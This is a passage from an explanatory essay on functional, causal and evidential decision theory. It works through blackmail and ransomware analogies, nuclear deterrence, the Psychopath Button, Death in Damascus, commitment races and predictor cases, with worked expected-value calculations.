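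The worse the penalty is compared with the demand, the more accurate the blackmailer has to be before FDT recommends refusing. If he demands $1,000 and the penalty is death, with V at $10 million, his error rate must be below about 1 in 10,000.

A blackmailer can exploit this by choosing how much to demand. An FDT company pays any ransom below ε × L / (1 − ε), which is about $505,000 if the gang errs 1% of the time and about $5.6 million if it errs 10%. A gang that errs more often can therefore extract more. A CDT company would pay almost $50 million in either case.

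The two kinds of mistake may also have different rates. Let a be the probability that the gang attacks a company that would refuse, and b the probability that it attacks one that would pay. The expected loss is a × L for a company that would refuse and b × D for one that would pay, so refusing is better only if a / b is below D / L. For refusing to be better in this example, the gang must be more than 50 times as likely to attack a payer as a refuser.

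A case in *The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate 1* shows why the ratio matters. Each year, a blackmailer threatens to reveal one person's most embarrassing secrets unless they pay him $1. There is a one in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) chance that he threatens someone who wouldn't pay. Omnizoid thinks refusing would be crazy. Heighn puts the harm from exposure at $1 million and defends refusing, because the blackmailer almost never threatens a refuser.

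Heighn concedes that the description also fits a blackmailer who threatens everyone in a world where hardly anyone refuses. In that case a equals b, and FDT recommends paying the dollar. Having few refusers among past victims is therefore weak evidence that refusing deters blackmailers. The agent also needs to know how common refusers are among the people the blackmailer did not threaten.

### Mechanical blackmail

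Yudkowsky and Soares take the mechanical blackmail problem from a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She predicts the agent perfectly and starts the program only if she expects the agent to pay.

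An agent following CDT or EDT pays, because the program is already running and paying $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows this, so she can safely start the program. Both kinds of agent would have paid beforehand for a way to bind themselves to refuse. An FDT agent refuses without binding itself, so the blackmailer never starts the program.

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider an imperfect blackmailer, who always threatens agents that would pay and has a 0.09% chance of threatening an agent that would refuse. Refusing costs $900 in expectation, and paying costs $1,000. FDT recommends that an agent refuse even when it is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares add that FDT would recommend paying if the error rate were 0.011%, but this looks like a slip, because refusing would then cost only $110 in expectation. The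 break-even rate is 0.1%, and they may have meant 0.11%, at which refusing would cost $1,100.

The blackmailer is careful because she could lose much more than she could gain. If she thinks the agent will pay with probability p, her expected gain from starting the program is p × $1,000 and her expected loss is (1 − p) × $1,000,000. She should start it only if p is above 99.9%.

### XOR blackmail

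In the XOR blackmail problem, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of two statements is true (hence "XOR", short for "exclusive or"): there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't pay. The letter explains all this, and the agent who receives it has to decide whether to pay.

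EDT recommends paying. Once the letter has arrived, the agent can infer from paying that the house is free of termites and from refusing that it is infested, so EDT compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000. CDT and FDT recommend refusing, because paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites.

Suppose that 10% of houses have termites and the predictor never errs. Among 1,000 agents of each kind, the results are as follows.

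| | Agents that would pay | Agents that would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 100 | 100 |
| Letters sent | 900, all to houses without termites | 100, all to houses with termites |
| Money paid to the predictor | $900,000 | $0 |

If t is the probability of termites before any letter arrives, the expected cost is t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000 for a policy of paying and t × $1,000,000 for a policy of refusing. When t is 10%, these come to $100,900 and $100,000. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper that sets out FDT and works through this case, uses a simpler calculation that charges a payer $1,000 even when no letter arrives. This slightly overstates the cost of paying but doesn't change the recommendation.

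Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent pays here even if it knows itself perfectly. EDT's defenders therefore can't reply as they do to the smoking lesion problem, where they say that an agent who knows its own urges already has the relevant evidence.

The letter is frightening, but it isn't really a threat, because its author has no power over the termites. FDT would recommend refusing to pay no matter how often he was wrong. In mechanical blackmail, the agent's policy affects whether she suffers the million-dollar loss, so FDT's recommendation depends on the blackmailer's accuracy.

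### Bomb as a ransomware attack

The July 2026 defence that proposed pragmatic FDT argues that Bomb, if the note is informative, has the structure of a ransomware attack.

| Bomb | Ransomware |
|---|---|
| The predictor expects Right, so she plants a bomb and leaves a note | The extortionist expects payment, so he locks the company's data and leaves a demand |
| The agent pays $100 and takes Right | The company pays and recovers its data |
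| The agent takes Left despite the bomb | The company refuses and loses its data |
| The predictor expects Left and plants no bomb | The extortionist expects a refusal and doesn't attack |

In the extortion comparison, a refusal hurts the extortionist, who has wasted his work and may attract the police and bad publicity. This gives him a motive for leaving refusers alone, whereas the predictor in MacAskill's Bomb follows her rule for no stated reason.

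In game theory terms, a perfect predictor is what Macé calls a "Stackelberg follower", a player who sees the other player's move and then makes her own best reply. The agent is the leader, even though it acts later, because the predictor responds to what the agent is going to do.

The comparison helps FDT mainly because a company that never pays ransoms sounds more sensible than an agent that chooses a box with a bomb in it. But the company's policy is sensible partly because of facts that MacAskill deliberately excluded from Bomb. Criminals may attack a real company again, and others may hear whether it paid. CDT takes these effects into account. Refusing costs the company $49 million more than paying, so CDT recommends refusing if it would prevent more than 49 later ransoms of $1 million. The agent in Bomb will never face another predictor, so it can't justify taking Left as a way to discourage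 future threats.

The defence also objects that weighing a lethal explosion against $100 tempts people to play safe out of fear, and it raises the same objection to one of Schwarz's cases, which weighs ruin against paying a blackmailer $1. The stakes in the ransom example are less lopsided, so the accuracy that FDT requires for refusal falls from 99.999% in Bomb to about 98%. A gang guessing how a board of directors will behave under pressure may still be much less accurate than that.

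Some extortionists also have little reason to avoid refusers. If a failed attack costs the gang c and a successful one brings in a ransom of D, the gang profits on average from attacking any company whose probability of paying is above c / (c + D). If c is $100,000 and D is $1 million, that threshold is only about 9%, so the gang would attack many companies that it expects to refuse. By contrast, the blackmailer in mechanical blackmail needed to be 99.9% sure that her victim would pay, because a refusal would ruin her too.

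### Intending to retaliate

If a company's policy of refusing to pay fails to prevent an attack, the company has to accept a terrible loss. In nuclear deterrence, the side making the threat has this problem, because carrying out a threat that has failed may only add to the destruction.

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a nation that believes only the threat of nuclear retaliation can prevent a nuclear attack. Its rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or espionage, so the nation must really intend to retaliate. But retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, and the nation knows that if an attack came, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to strike back.

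Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation and gives it four conditions. First, preventing a very harmful and unjust offence probably requires the agent to intend to harm innocent people. Second, this intention would very likely prevent the offence. Third, the threatened harm is roughly as large as the harm of the offence, or smaller. Fourth, if the offence happened anyway, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

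He argues that forming the intention can be right even though acting on it would be wrong. Suppose the intention lowers the chance of an attack from 20% to 1%, and retaliation would do as much harm as the attack. If an attack does harm H, the expected harm falls from 0.2H to 0.01 × 2H, or 0.02H. When the two harms are equal, the intention reduces expected harm if it cuts the chance of an attack by more than half.

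This contradicts what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that intending to do what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong. The principle usually holds because an intention matters mainly through the act it leads to. A deterrent intention also influences other people, and if it deters them, the agent never performs the act.

Kavka then argues that a rational and morally good agent can't form this intention. It knows it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and intending to act against those reasons wouldn't be rational. The agent might therefore have to corrupt itself, for example through re-education that leaves it caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. It could also hand the decision to a machine, or to people known to be eager to punish. If the agent is already vengeful enough to retaliate, reforming may even be wrong.

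David Lewis mentions more ordinary objections in *Devil's Bargains*. The intention might be too risky, fail to deter, or damage relations between the two sides, and there might be a better way to dissuade the enemy.

Kavka's position resembles MacAskill's view of Bomb, on which it can be good to have a disposition that leads to an irrational act, but Kavka is mainly concerned with morality. David Gauthier's position in 1984 was closer to FDT. Dworkin (1985) explains in *Nuclear Intentions* that Kavka and Lewis treat making a threat and carrying it out as separate questions, whereas Gauthier holds that if a threat is rational to make, carrying it out needs no further justification. Brams and Kilgour object that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if a prior commitment guarantees that the retaliator will act.

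In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) develops his view with a story about two farmers. One farmer's crops ripen first, and he wants his neighbour's help in return for helping her a week later. But he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, and he doesn't care about her or his reputation. Once she has helped him, returning the favour would only take up his time. If he decides on that basis, she will foresee that he won't help her and leave him to harvest alone.

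Gauthier argues that the farmer should assess whole courses of action. The farmer can't plan to sincerely assure his neighbour and then let her down, because a sincere assurance requires him to intend to keep it. His best available plan is to give the assurance and honour it, so he has a reason to help her even after he has got what he wanted.

Gauthier seems to have changed his mind about threats. According to MacIntosh (2013), Gauthier's 1984 theory supposedly counts both keeping assurances and carrying out deterrent threats as rational, while his 1994 theory counts only keeping assurances.

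One difference between the two could justify this. The farmer who returns the favour is still better off than if he had harvested alone, while a nation that retaliates after deterrence has failed is usually no better off than if it had never made the threat. One could turn this into a rule of following through on a policy only if you still end up better off than if you had never adopted it.

By that rule, Parfit's hitchhiker should pay the driver, since losing $1,000 is better than dying in the desert. The agent in Bomb should take Right, because burning to death is worse than having planned to pay $100 all along. These verdicts match the intuitions of people who would pay the driver but not take Left, and they don't rely on gratitude. But the victim of mechanical blackmail should also pay under this rule, so an agent that followed it would be as easy to blackmail as one that followed CDT.

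### Threateners that a policy of refusal doesn't stop

Some blackmailers don't predict whether their victims will pay. If a gang attacks every company it can reach, a policy of refusing costs $50 million and one of paying costs $1 million, so FDT recommends paying. Now suppose that each company will meet one gang, which is indiscriminate with probability g and otherwise predicts perfectly. Refusing then costs g × $50 million on average and paying costs $1 million, so refusing is better only if g is below 2%.

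At a g of 1%, FDT recommends refusing, at an expected cost of $500,000. A refuser who is attacked knows that the gang is indiscriminate and that refusing won't deter it. But a victim who paid for that reason would pay whenever a gang attacked, so the gangs that predict victims' responses would attack too.

If the company could tell the gangs apart, it would do much better to pay only the indiscriminate ones, at an expected cost of $10,000. But then a gang that predicts would have a reason to pretend to be indiscriminate.

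A commenter in the debate over FDT describes a similar problem for Parfit's hitchhiker. One driver looks for stranded people and rescues them in return for a tenth of their income each year. Another strands people on purpose so that he can charge them the same fee. An FDT agent that could distinguish the two would pay the first and refuse the second, so the second driver has a reason to hide what he did. A CDT agent can't be trusted to pay, so the second driver won't strand it, but the first won't rescue it.

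A gang may also punish refusers to build a reputation. Suppose it attacks every company that would pay and one in every 40 that would refuse. Refusing now costs an expected $1.25 million, more than the ransom, so FDT companies will pay if they know what the gang does. If they all pay, the gang has no refusers to punish, and its policy costs it nothing. It has then extorted money with the kind of deterrent threat that Kavka describes. If some companies refuse anyway and each failed attack costs $100,000, the gang still profits from the policy as long as it frightens more than one company into paying for every ten refusers it attacks.

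The hardest cases involve a threatener who commits first. Suppose a gang releases a program that attacks every company, restores the data only on payment, and can't be recalled. If the gang never considered how companies would respond, the attack doesn't depend on anyone's decision function, and FDT recommends paying. But if the gang released the program because it predicted that companies would give in to an attack nobody could call off, its decision depended on theirs, and FDT may recommend refusing, so that such programs aren't worth releasing.

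The two programs may look identical to the company, so it has to estimate the probability that the gang predicted its response. The two sides can also end up racing to commit to a policy first. Kavka notes that a small country may deter a larger one from invading if the small country is disposed to resist even when resistance would be suicidal. This can work only if the larger country learns of that disposition before committing to the invasion.

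## Deciding before a deadline

The calculations so far assume that an agent can think for as long as it needs, but a company under attack may have an hour to respond, and someone facing a wild animal a few seconds. CDT has trouble with deadlines because its recommendation can change while the agent is thinking, so the choice may depend on when the thinking stops. FDT's problem is that a predictor who knows the agent will be in a hurry predicts its hurried choice, which may differ from the choice it would make after careful thought.

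### The Psychopath Button

In 2007, Andy Egan published the best-known example of CDT's problem. In it, you can press a button that kills every psychopath. You would prefer a world without psychopaths, but you would much rather live among them than die. You are confident that you aren't one, but you also think that hardly anyone except a psychopath would press the button. Pressing it doesn't make anyone a psychopath.

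Suppose that pressing is worth +10 if you are not a psychopath and −90 if you are, and that not pressing is worth 0, as in Schwarz's *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*. Suppose also that the probability that you are a psychopath is 95% if you press and 5% if you don't.

EDT values pressing at 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−90) = −85, so it recommends refraining. CDT uses the same probability that you are a psychopath whether you press or refrain. If you start out sure that you will refrain, that probability is 5%. Pressing is then worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−90) = +5, so CDT recommends pressing.

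But as you start to lean towards pressing, you get evidence that you are a psychopath. Let p be your inclination to press, meaning the probability you give to ending up pressing. The probability that you are a psychopath is then

0.05 × (1 − p) + 0.95 × p = 0.05 + 0.9p

and CDT values pressing at 10 − 100 × (0.05 + 0.9p), or 5 − 90p.

| Inclination to press | Probability of being a psychopath | CDT's value for pressing |
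|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | +5 |
| 2% | 6.8% | +3.2 |
| 5.6% | 10% | 0 |
| 10% | 14% | −4 |
| 50% | 50% | −40 |
| 100% | 95% | −85 |

When your inclination to press is below 1 in 18 (about 5.6%), pressing looks better and your inclination rises. Above that point, refraining looks better and it falls. At 1 in 18, you are indifferent, so it has no reason to change. Schwarz puts this equilibrium at 10% because he assumes that only psychopaths press.

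A CDT agent at the equilibrium still has to act. Schwarz thinks CDT recommends a state of indecision, and that some process below the level of conscious reasoning then produces the act. If that process matches the agent's inclination, about 100 of every 1,800 such agents press the button. If the 95% figure also holds for them, 95 of the 100 die. The average result is −4.7, while agents that always refrain get 0.

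### When the thinking stops early

Joyce (2012) replies in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* that Egan misapplies CDT by making the agent choose before it has considered all the available information about what its acts would cause. That information includes the agent's own leaning towards pressing. Once the agent takes this leaning into account, CDT no longer recommends pressing over refraining.

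This is a good answer for an agent with plenty of time. But if the button will stop working in one second, the agent has to make a binding choice before it has taken everything in. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that Joyce's requirement covers only freely available information and does not address cases where thinking has a downside. He expects Joyce to agree that it can be rational to act before reaching equilibrium if the downside of further thought is too great, but that does not settle which act is rational.

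Armendt answers that CDT recommends whichever act looks best given the agent's beliefs when the agent stops deliberating. He compares this to an adviser who changes his advice as news comes in. The change doesn't show that the earlier advice was a mistake, because it was right given the information he had then.

If the agent deliberates in rounds, CDT's recommendation can, oddly, depend on the round in which time runs out. Suppose the agent's inclination to press jumps from 0% to 20%, falls to 2%, and then rises to 8%. The value of pressing goes from +5 to −13, then +3.2, then −2.2. CDT recommends pressing if time runs out in the first or third round, and refraining if it runs out in the second or fourth. Deliberation with smaller adjustments may settle without these swings, but an agent that never gets past the first round will still press.

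So a tight enough deadline brings back Egan's objection. Armendt can say that pressing was rational given what the agent believed, but 95% of those who press are psychopaths and will die, and the agent could have worked this out in one more step. Armendt doubts the intuition that refraining is the only rational choice, because that intuition comes from taking the one step and then stopping. If the agent then concluded that it was the kind of person who refrains, pressing would look attractive again.

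Frank Arntzenius allows no such intermediate stages. Armendt reports that, for Arntzenius, an ideally rational person is always at equilibrium, and the step-by-step model of deliberation is only an aid to seeing that an equilibrium exists. An ideal agent is therefore no worse off with only a second to decide. Real people have to work out where the equilibrium is, which can be hard when the payoffs are uneven, and Arntzenius's requirement gives them no guidance until they find it.

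Armendt says people in a hurry can "just pick". If they recognise that deliberation would end in a tie, they can skip it and choose either option. He thinks Joyce and Arntzenius could accept this too. Just picking works well when the options are symmetrical, but it is risky here. The options tie only while the agent is about 94% sure that it will refrain, and an agent that knows it picks by tossing a fair coin is only 50% sure. If pressing after a coin toss is as strong a sign of psychopathy as any other pressing, the value of pressing under CDT is then −40.

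Schwarz questions whether a rational agent could ever start with an estimate of +5. If pressing were rational and you knew you were rational, you would expect to press, so you couldn't be confident that you weren't a psychopath. He allows that an agent might have no access to its own deliberation and learn what it will do only by watching itself do it. A person acting on reflex is in much the same position. For such an agent, +5 may be the only estimate available before it acts.

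Schwarz also answers Arif Ahmed's argument that CDT must recommend pressing the button. Ahmed adds a button B that does the same thing for a small fee but isn't a sign of psychopathy. Pressing B is better than doing nothing, and CDT ranks the original button above B because B has a fee. Ahmed concludes that CDT must also rank the original button above doing nothing. Schwarz replies that the value of pressing the original button depends on the other options. If the two buttons are the only options, a CDT agent expects to press the original one, concludes that it is probably a psychopath, and expects a result of about −90. If it can also do nothing, it mostly expects to refrain, and pressing the original button is worth 0.

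Bales (2018), in *Intentions and instability*, tries to show that CDT firmly recommends refraining if the options are intentions rather than acts. In his version, Lil can press a button that deactivates all androids, and only an android would be likely to press it. She thinks there is a 1% chance that she is one, so intending to press is worth +4. Once she forms the intention, the probability rises to 99% and the value falls to −94, so she changes her mind. Bales thinks she doesn't change it back, because rational people have a habit of reconsidering when the stakes become much higher, but not when they become much lower. Her life was at stake when she decided to refrain, whereas now only the androids are.

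If Lil can foresee all this, she has no reason to form an intention that she would only abandon. Bales values intending to press at −1 because of the wasted effort, so she refrains at once. This reasoning assumes that she would have time to abandon the intention. If the deadline is so tight that intending to press leads straight to pressing, the original payoffs apply and CDT again values the intention at +4.

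A defender of CDT can also accept the answer that Egan finds absurd. Williamson (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths*, argues that critics give too much weight to untutored intuitions about the button, and that anyone who accepts CDT's reasons for two-boxing can use them to defend its verdict here. This view works best under a deadline because the first calculation needs no correction, but most people who follow its advice will die.

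### Does EDT need time as well?

EDT's value for pressing stays at −85 however strongly the agent is inclined to press, because the calculation already assumes that the agent presses. As long as the 5% and 95% figures are fixed, an EDT agent with one second to decide reaches the same answer as one with an hour.

However, those figures may change. Defenders of EDT have argued that an agent that knows its own beliefs and desires learns nothing more from its choice. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) models how an agent might acquire this self-knowledge while thinking about Newcomb's problem. At the start, the agent thinks the box is 90% likely to be full if it takes one box and 10% likely if it takes both, so one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. As the agent learns about its own attitudes, the two probabilities move closer together. Once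 they differ by less than 0.1 percentage points, the extra $1,000 outweighs the evidence, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

An agent of this kind may lean towards taking one box at first and later towards taking both. If the deadline comes early, it takes one box. A predictor who foresaw the interruption would have put the million in that box, so the agent would gain from being rushed.

The same process could change EDT's answer about the button. If self-examination brought the probability that you are a psychopath, given that you press, below 10%, EDT would recommend pressing. In an earlier model by Brian Skyrms, an EDT agent could get stuck, almost sure of taking one box but never fully decided. Huttegger's agent doesn't get stuck because it keeps examining itself even when the two options look equally good. He admits that taking in all available information is very demanding for real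 people, for whom thinking always takes time and effort, but he ignores those demands to study an ideal case. Ellery Eells did include urgency in his model, so that an agent short of time avoids staying undecided. Huttegger objects that this urgency isn't part of the agent's preferences, so Eells was in effect proposing a new decision theory.

### Death in Damascus

Unlike the Psychopath Button, where refraining is always safe, Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus (1978) has no safe option. Death meets a man in Damascus and tells him that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him and says he was surprised to see him in Damascus, because their appointment was in Aleppo. Death's appointment book is based on reliable predictions made weeks earlier, and the man lives only if the book names the wrong city.

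*Cheating Death in Damascus* makes Death a perfect predictor and charges the man $1 to travel. Suppose V is $10 million and he is 90% sure that he will stay. He then thinks Death is probably in Damascus, so CDT values staying at $1 million and fleeing at $8,999,999. As he becomes more inclined to flee, he begins to expect Death in Aleppo, and staying looks better. CDT values the two options equally when he is 50.000005% sure that he will stay.

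If the agent runs out of time before reaching the equilibrium, he goes to whichever city looks safer at that moment, and a perfect predictor has already written that city down. If he reaches the equilibrium and tosses a mental coin, Death has foreseen the result of that too. All CDT agents therefore die, and nearly half of them pay $1 beforehand.

FDT recommends staying. If the man's decision function returned "stay", Death would be in Damascus, and if it returned "flee", Death would be in Aleppo. He dies either way, and staying saves him the dollar that fleeing would cost. EDT also recommends staying. Neither theory needs rounds of deliberation here, so having only ten seconds to decide doesn't put him at a disadvantage.

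In a variant by Ahmed, travel is free and the man can pay $1 for a truly random coin, which Death can't predict, to choose the city. Without the coin he will certainly die, and with it he has an even chance of living. FDT and EDT recommend buying it. CDT doesn't, at least in Joyce's and Arntzenius's versions, because one of the cities always seems to offer at least a 50% chance of survival for nothing. Under CDT, that city is worth at least $5 million, while the coin is worth $4,999,999 after its price. The coin is also the fastest way to decide, since whoever has one can stop deliberating. In Paul Weirich's version, randomising doesn't help, because Death comes to find anybody who does it.

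A defender of CDT might adopt some other rule for unstable cases and buy the coin. *Cheating Death in Damascus* therefore adds a case in which FDT recommends an act that is worse than the alternatives wherever Death is. In this case, immortality is worth only $1,000 to the man. He can also climb Mount Olympus for $1,001, and if he dies there he gets a conversation with the gods that he values at $1,501. Wherever Death is, staying in Damascus and going to Aleppo are both better than climbing, so every standard version of CDT rules out the climb. But Death will be wherever the man goes, so he ends up $500 ahead if he climbs and gets nothing in either city.

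### What a predictor of a hurried agent predicts

FDT's answer to the Psychopath Button depends on what makes someone a psychopath. *Cheating Death in Damascus* prefers a reading on which psychopaths are people who would do certain things in certain circumstances. On that reading, you would be a psychopath if your decision function returned "press", so FDT recommends not pressing.

The answer changes if psychopathy is more like a brain lesion. In the paper's example, Murder Lesion, you are deciding whether to shoot a despot, and a fifth of the population has a lesion that makes people more likely to shoot and certain to miss. Missing is worth −30, hitting is worth +10, and not shooting is worth 0. FDT is a fixed function whose inputs determine its output, so no lesion can alter that output. The lesion must work in some other way, perhaps by making some people shoot whatever FDT recommends.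 In cases where FDT's output does determine the choice, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = +2, so FDT recommends it. By the same reasoning, if 5% of people are psychopaths whatever their decision function returns, FDT values pressing Egan's button at +5 and recommends pressing.

A deadline changes the function from observations to acts. F₁₀(x) is what an agent does on observing x when it has ten seconds, and F₃₆₀₀(x) is what it does when it has an hour. These acts can differ even when the agent, its values and its observation are the same. A predictor who simulates the agent in a ten-second problem computes F₁₀. What the agent would have done with an hour doesn't affect her prediction unless it affects what the agent does in ten seconds.

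Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem needs a minute to work out that one-boxing is the better policy, but it has only ten seconds, and its default when time runs out is to take both boxes. The predictor is right 99% of the time, so it has probably predicted this. The agent's expected payoff is $11,000, even though it would have one-boxed if it had been able to finish. If its default had been to take one box, its expected payoff would have been $990,000. A one-boxing default therefore raises its expected payoff by $979,000, but the agent may never have considered what its default should be.

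It helps to work out a policy in advance. FDT recommends the best output for F₁₀, but finding that output may take more than ten seconds. An agent that has already done the calculation can look up the result in time, and a predictor who models the agent accurately will take the stored answer into account. A resolution that the agent would forget or abandon in a panic doesn't change F₁₀.

An agent without a prepared policy can still make a rough comparison. Pragmatic FDT, described earlier, falls back on CDT's recommendation unless the agent finds a link worth acting on between its decision and a prediction. Weak evidence of that link is enough to justify paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, but no agent could gather enough evidence in a few seconds to justify taking Left in Bomb.

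Mistakes caused by haste also differ greatly in severity. If the predictor in Bomb foresees that a hurried agent will take Right, the agent loses $100. If the driver foresees that a hurried hitchhiker will run off without paying, the hitchhiker probably dies. Someone with time to prepare only one response should therefore prepare to pay the driver.

### The emperor's bear

A case from an online forum combines a deadline with a policy that can be fatal. An emperor who enjoys watching his bear hunt people has captured you and put you in a forest, where you have a 25% chance of tiring the bear out by dodging round trees. He doesn't want to set the bear on anyone who won't run, because a poor chase spoils its training. You shout that you will stand still and bare your throat. The emperor, who reads faces with 99% accuracy, studies yours and replies that you won't, but that he would have let you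 go if it had been true. He opens the cage, and the bear charges at you at 30 miles an hour.

| Policy if the bear comes | Emperor reads you correctly (99%) | Emperor misreads you (1%) | Chance of survival before release | Chance of survival after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | He keeps the bear in its cage | He releases it and you die | 99% | 0% |
| Run | He releases it and you have a 25% chance | He keeps the bear in its cage | About 26% | 25% |

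FDT recommends standing still, while CDT and EDT recommend running once the bear is loose. If the emperor's accuracy is *a*, the probability of survival is *a* for a policy of standing still and (1 − *a*) + 0.25*a* for a policy of running. Standing still is the better policy when *a* is above 1 / 1.75, or about 57%. This threshold doesn't depend on how much survival is worth because, unlike in Bomb, both policies put the same thing at risk.

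On the forum, the critic of FDT objected that the problem begins with the bear already on its way. You are not in a world where the emperor kept the cage shut, and nothing you do now can put the bear back. On this view, FDT doesn't account for the point at which you have to choose.

One reply was that this confuses what happens first with what comes first logically. The emperor opened the cage before you moved, but he opened it because you were going to run. If you had been going to stand still, he would have foreseen it and left the cage closed.

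Another participant found it strange to be so confident in anyone's face-reading. The 99% would have to hold among people who feel as committed to standing still as you do. Among them, 99% of those he sets the bear on would have to run, and 99% of those he spares would have to be people who wouldn't have run. If you believed that, the participant argued, running would be choosing to have the bear set on you. The participant also thought an agent that ignored this reasoning would be easy to exploit, since others could work out which facts it treats as settled and arrange them to suit themselves.

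The replies are right that standing still is the better policy, but the emperor still misreads 1% of captives. Of 10,000 captives who would stand still, 9,900 never meet the bear, and 100 meet it and die. Of 10,000 who would run, 9,900 meet the bear and about 2,475 of them get away, so about 2,575 survive, including the 100 whom the emperor misreads. Someone who would stand still and sees the bear coming knows that the emperor has misread them. The critic is asking what that person should do, and as in Bomb, the answer depends on whether Follow-Through is true.

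Standing still remains the better policy under much more doubt than taking Left does. It is better unless, before the cage opens, the chance that the emperor sets the bear on everyone is above about 75%. In Bomb, a comparable doubt of 1 in 100,000 is enough to make Right the better policy.

Suppose you initially thought there was a 10% chance that the emperor releases the bear on everyone, and you know that you would stand still. Once the bear appears, however, you should raise that to about 92%. This update doesn't change FDT's recommendation, just as seeing the bomb doesn't change it.

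The captive also has only seconds to decide. The emperor is predicting what the captive will do when a bear charges, so he should release the bear if the captive has decided on principle to stand still but would bolt in terror. The captive's shouted promise may be false even if it is sincere.

### Racing to commit

In the bear case, a policy of standing still works because the emperor can read it before he acts. When two agents can read each other, each has a reason to settle its policy before the other does. Daniel Kokotajlo called this problem a "commitment race" in 2019. Agents that care about consequences may rush to make commitments before they have thought them through, and the results can be disastrous.

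The game of chicken shows how this happens. Two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses $1,000 and the other gains $1,000. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. If neither swerves, both die. A driver who has thrown away their steering wheel wins, as long as the other driver notices and still has a wheel.

Suppose each driver must decide whether to commit without knowing what the other has done. A driver who stays flexible will see a committed opponent and swerve. Let r be the probability that the other driver commits. Committing is worth (1 − r) × $1,000 − r × $10,000,000, and staying flexible is worth −r × $1,000. Committing is better only if r is below 1 in 10,000. Each driver would therefore like to commit early enough to be the only one, but if both commit to try to win the $1,000, they both die.

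The race to commit can also happen while the drivers are still deciding what to do, if they can work out each other's plans by reasoning. A driver who thinks for longer may discover that the other has already committed, and will then have to give way. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit after less thought. This creates a deadline for both of them, which moves earlier as each tries to commit first.

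FDT removes the race between exact copies in the same position. Each would see that if its decision function returned "don't swerve", both would die, so both swerve. FDT helps less when the drivers reason differently and neither knows how far the other's choice depends on its own. UDT's advice to choose a policy before observing anything doesn't settle the matter either, because UDT doesn't specify how much an agent should work out about its opponent first. Working something out can be as damaging here as seeing it.

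### An agent that out-computes its predictor

Extra thinking time can also hurt an agent that has no rival. In a version of Newcomb's problem that LessWrong contributors call Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor, enough to simulate all her reasoning and find out what she predicted. She relies on a short argument about how the agent will choose, because she can't simulate its whole reasoning.

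Suppose the agent simulates the predictor before choosing. It now knows whether box B is full, and if it treats that as a settled fact, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking only box B. The predictor can foresee this without simulating the agent, because she only has to notice that an agent that works out her prediction will then take both boxes. She leaves box B empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A simpler agent that couldn't simulate her, and that took only box B because it knew she could follow its reasoning, would get $1,000,000.

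In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent stranded in the desert could die because it can work out everything the driver will conclude about it. If it treats her decision to offer a lift as already settled, it will see no reason to pay her once it reaches the city. The driver can predict this without following the rest of the agent's reasoning, so she drives on without it.

The agent would do better to choose its policy before simulating the predictor. It could treat the simulation's result like an observation and resolve to take one box whatever the result. The predictor could understand such a simple resolution and would fill the box. But the agent has to decide when to commit. If it commits too late, it already knows the prediction, and if it commits too early, it may not yet understand the problem well enough to know that one-boxing is a good policy, and it risks the kind of hasty commitment that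 Kokotajlo warned about. No version of FDT or UDT yet has a generally accepted rule for when an agent should stop calculating and choose its policy.

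## From the theory's recommendation to what the agent does

Even an agent with plenty of time may not do what its theory recommends. When it sees the bomb, three things can come apart:

- The recommendation is the act that a theory favours. For FDT this is Left, if the story is certain and the agent puts an ordinary finite value on its life.
- The output is the act that the agent's own decision procedure selects.
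- The behaviour is what the agent's body does.

An agent that accepts FDT might still output Right because it makes an arithmetic mistake or never fully adopted the theory. It might also output Left and then pull its hand away. In the comments on Heighn's 2021 defence of FDT, an opponent imagines the opposite accident, in which the agent reaches for Right, as predicted, but a cosmic ray strikes its brain and makes it grab Left. The bomb goes off even though the agent's procedure selected the safe box.

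FDT compares the possible outputs of the agent's decision procedure, while the predictor forecasts the agent's behaviour. FDT's figures for Bomb are therefore correct only if the agent reliably does what its procedure selects.

### What an agent learns from seeing the bomb

Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure, before entering the room, that it would take Left on seeing a bomb. Then it sees one.

Imagine 10²⁷ such agents, and suppose their confidence is accurate. About 10²⁴ of them would take Right, and nearly all of these find a bomb. The rest would take Left, and only about 999 of these find a bomb, because the predictor's error rate is 10⁻²⁴. Among the agents that see a bomb, then, only about 1 in 10²¹ takes Left. Bayes' rule gives the same figure:

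P(Left | bomb) = (0.999 × 10⁻²⁴) / (0.999 × 10⁻²⁴ + 0.001) ≈ 10⁻²¹

The agent should now be almost certain that it will take Right. FDT still recommends Left, but the agent has learned that its own procedure probably doesn't output what FDT recommends. To remain even 50% sure of taking Left, it would have needed to start out with only about 1 in 10²⁴ doubt that its procedure outputs FDT's recommendation, and nobody knows their own character that well.

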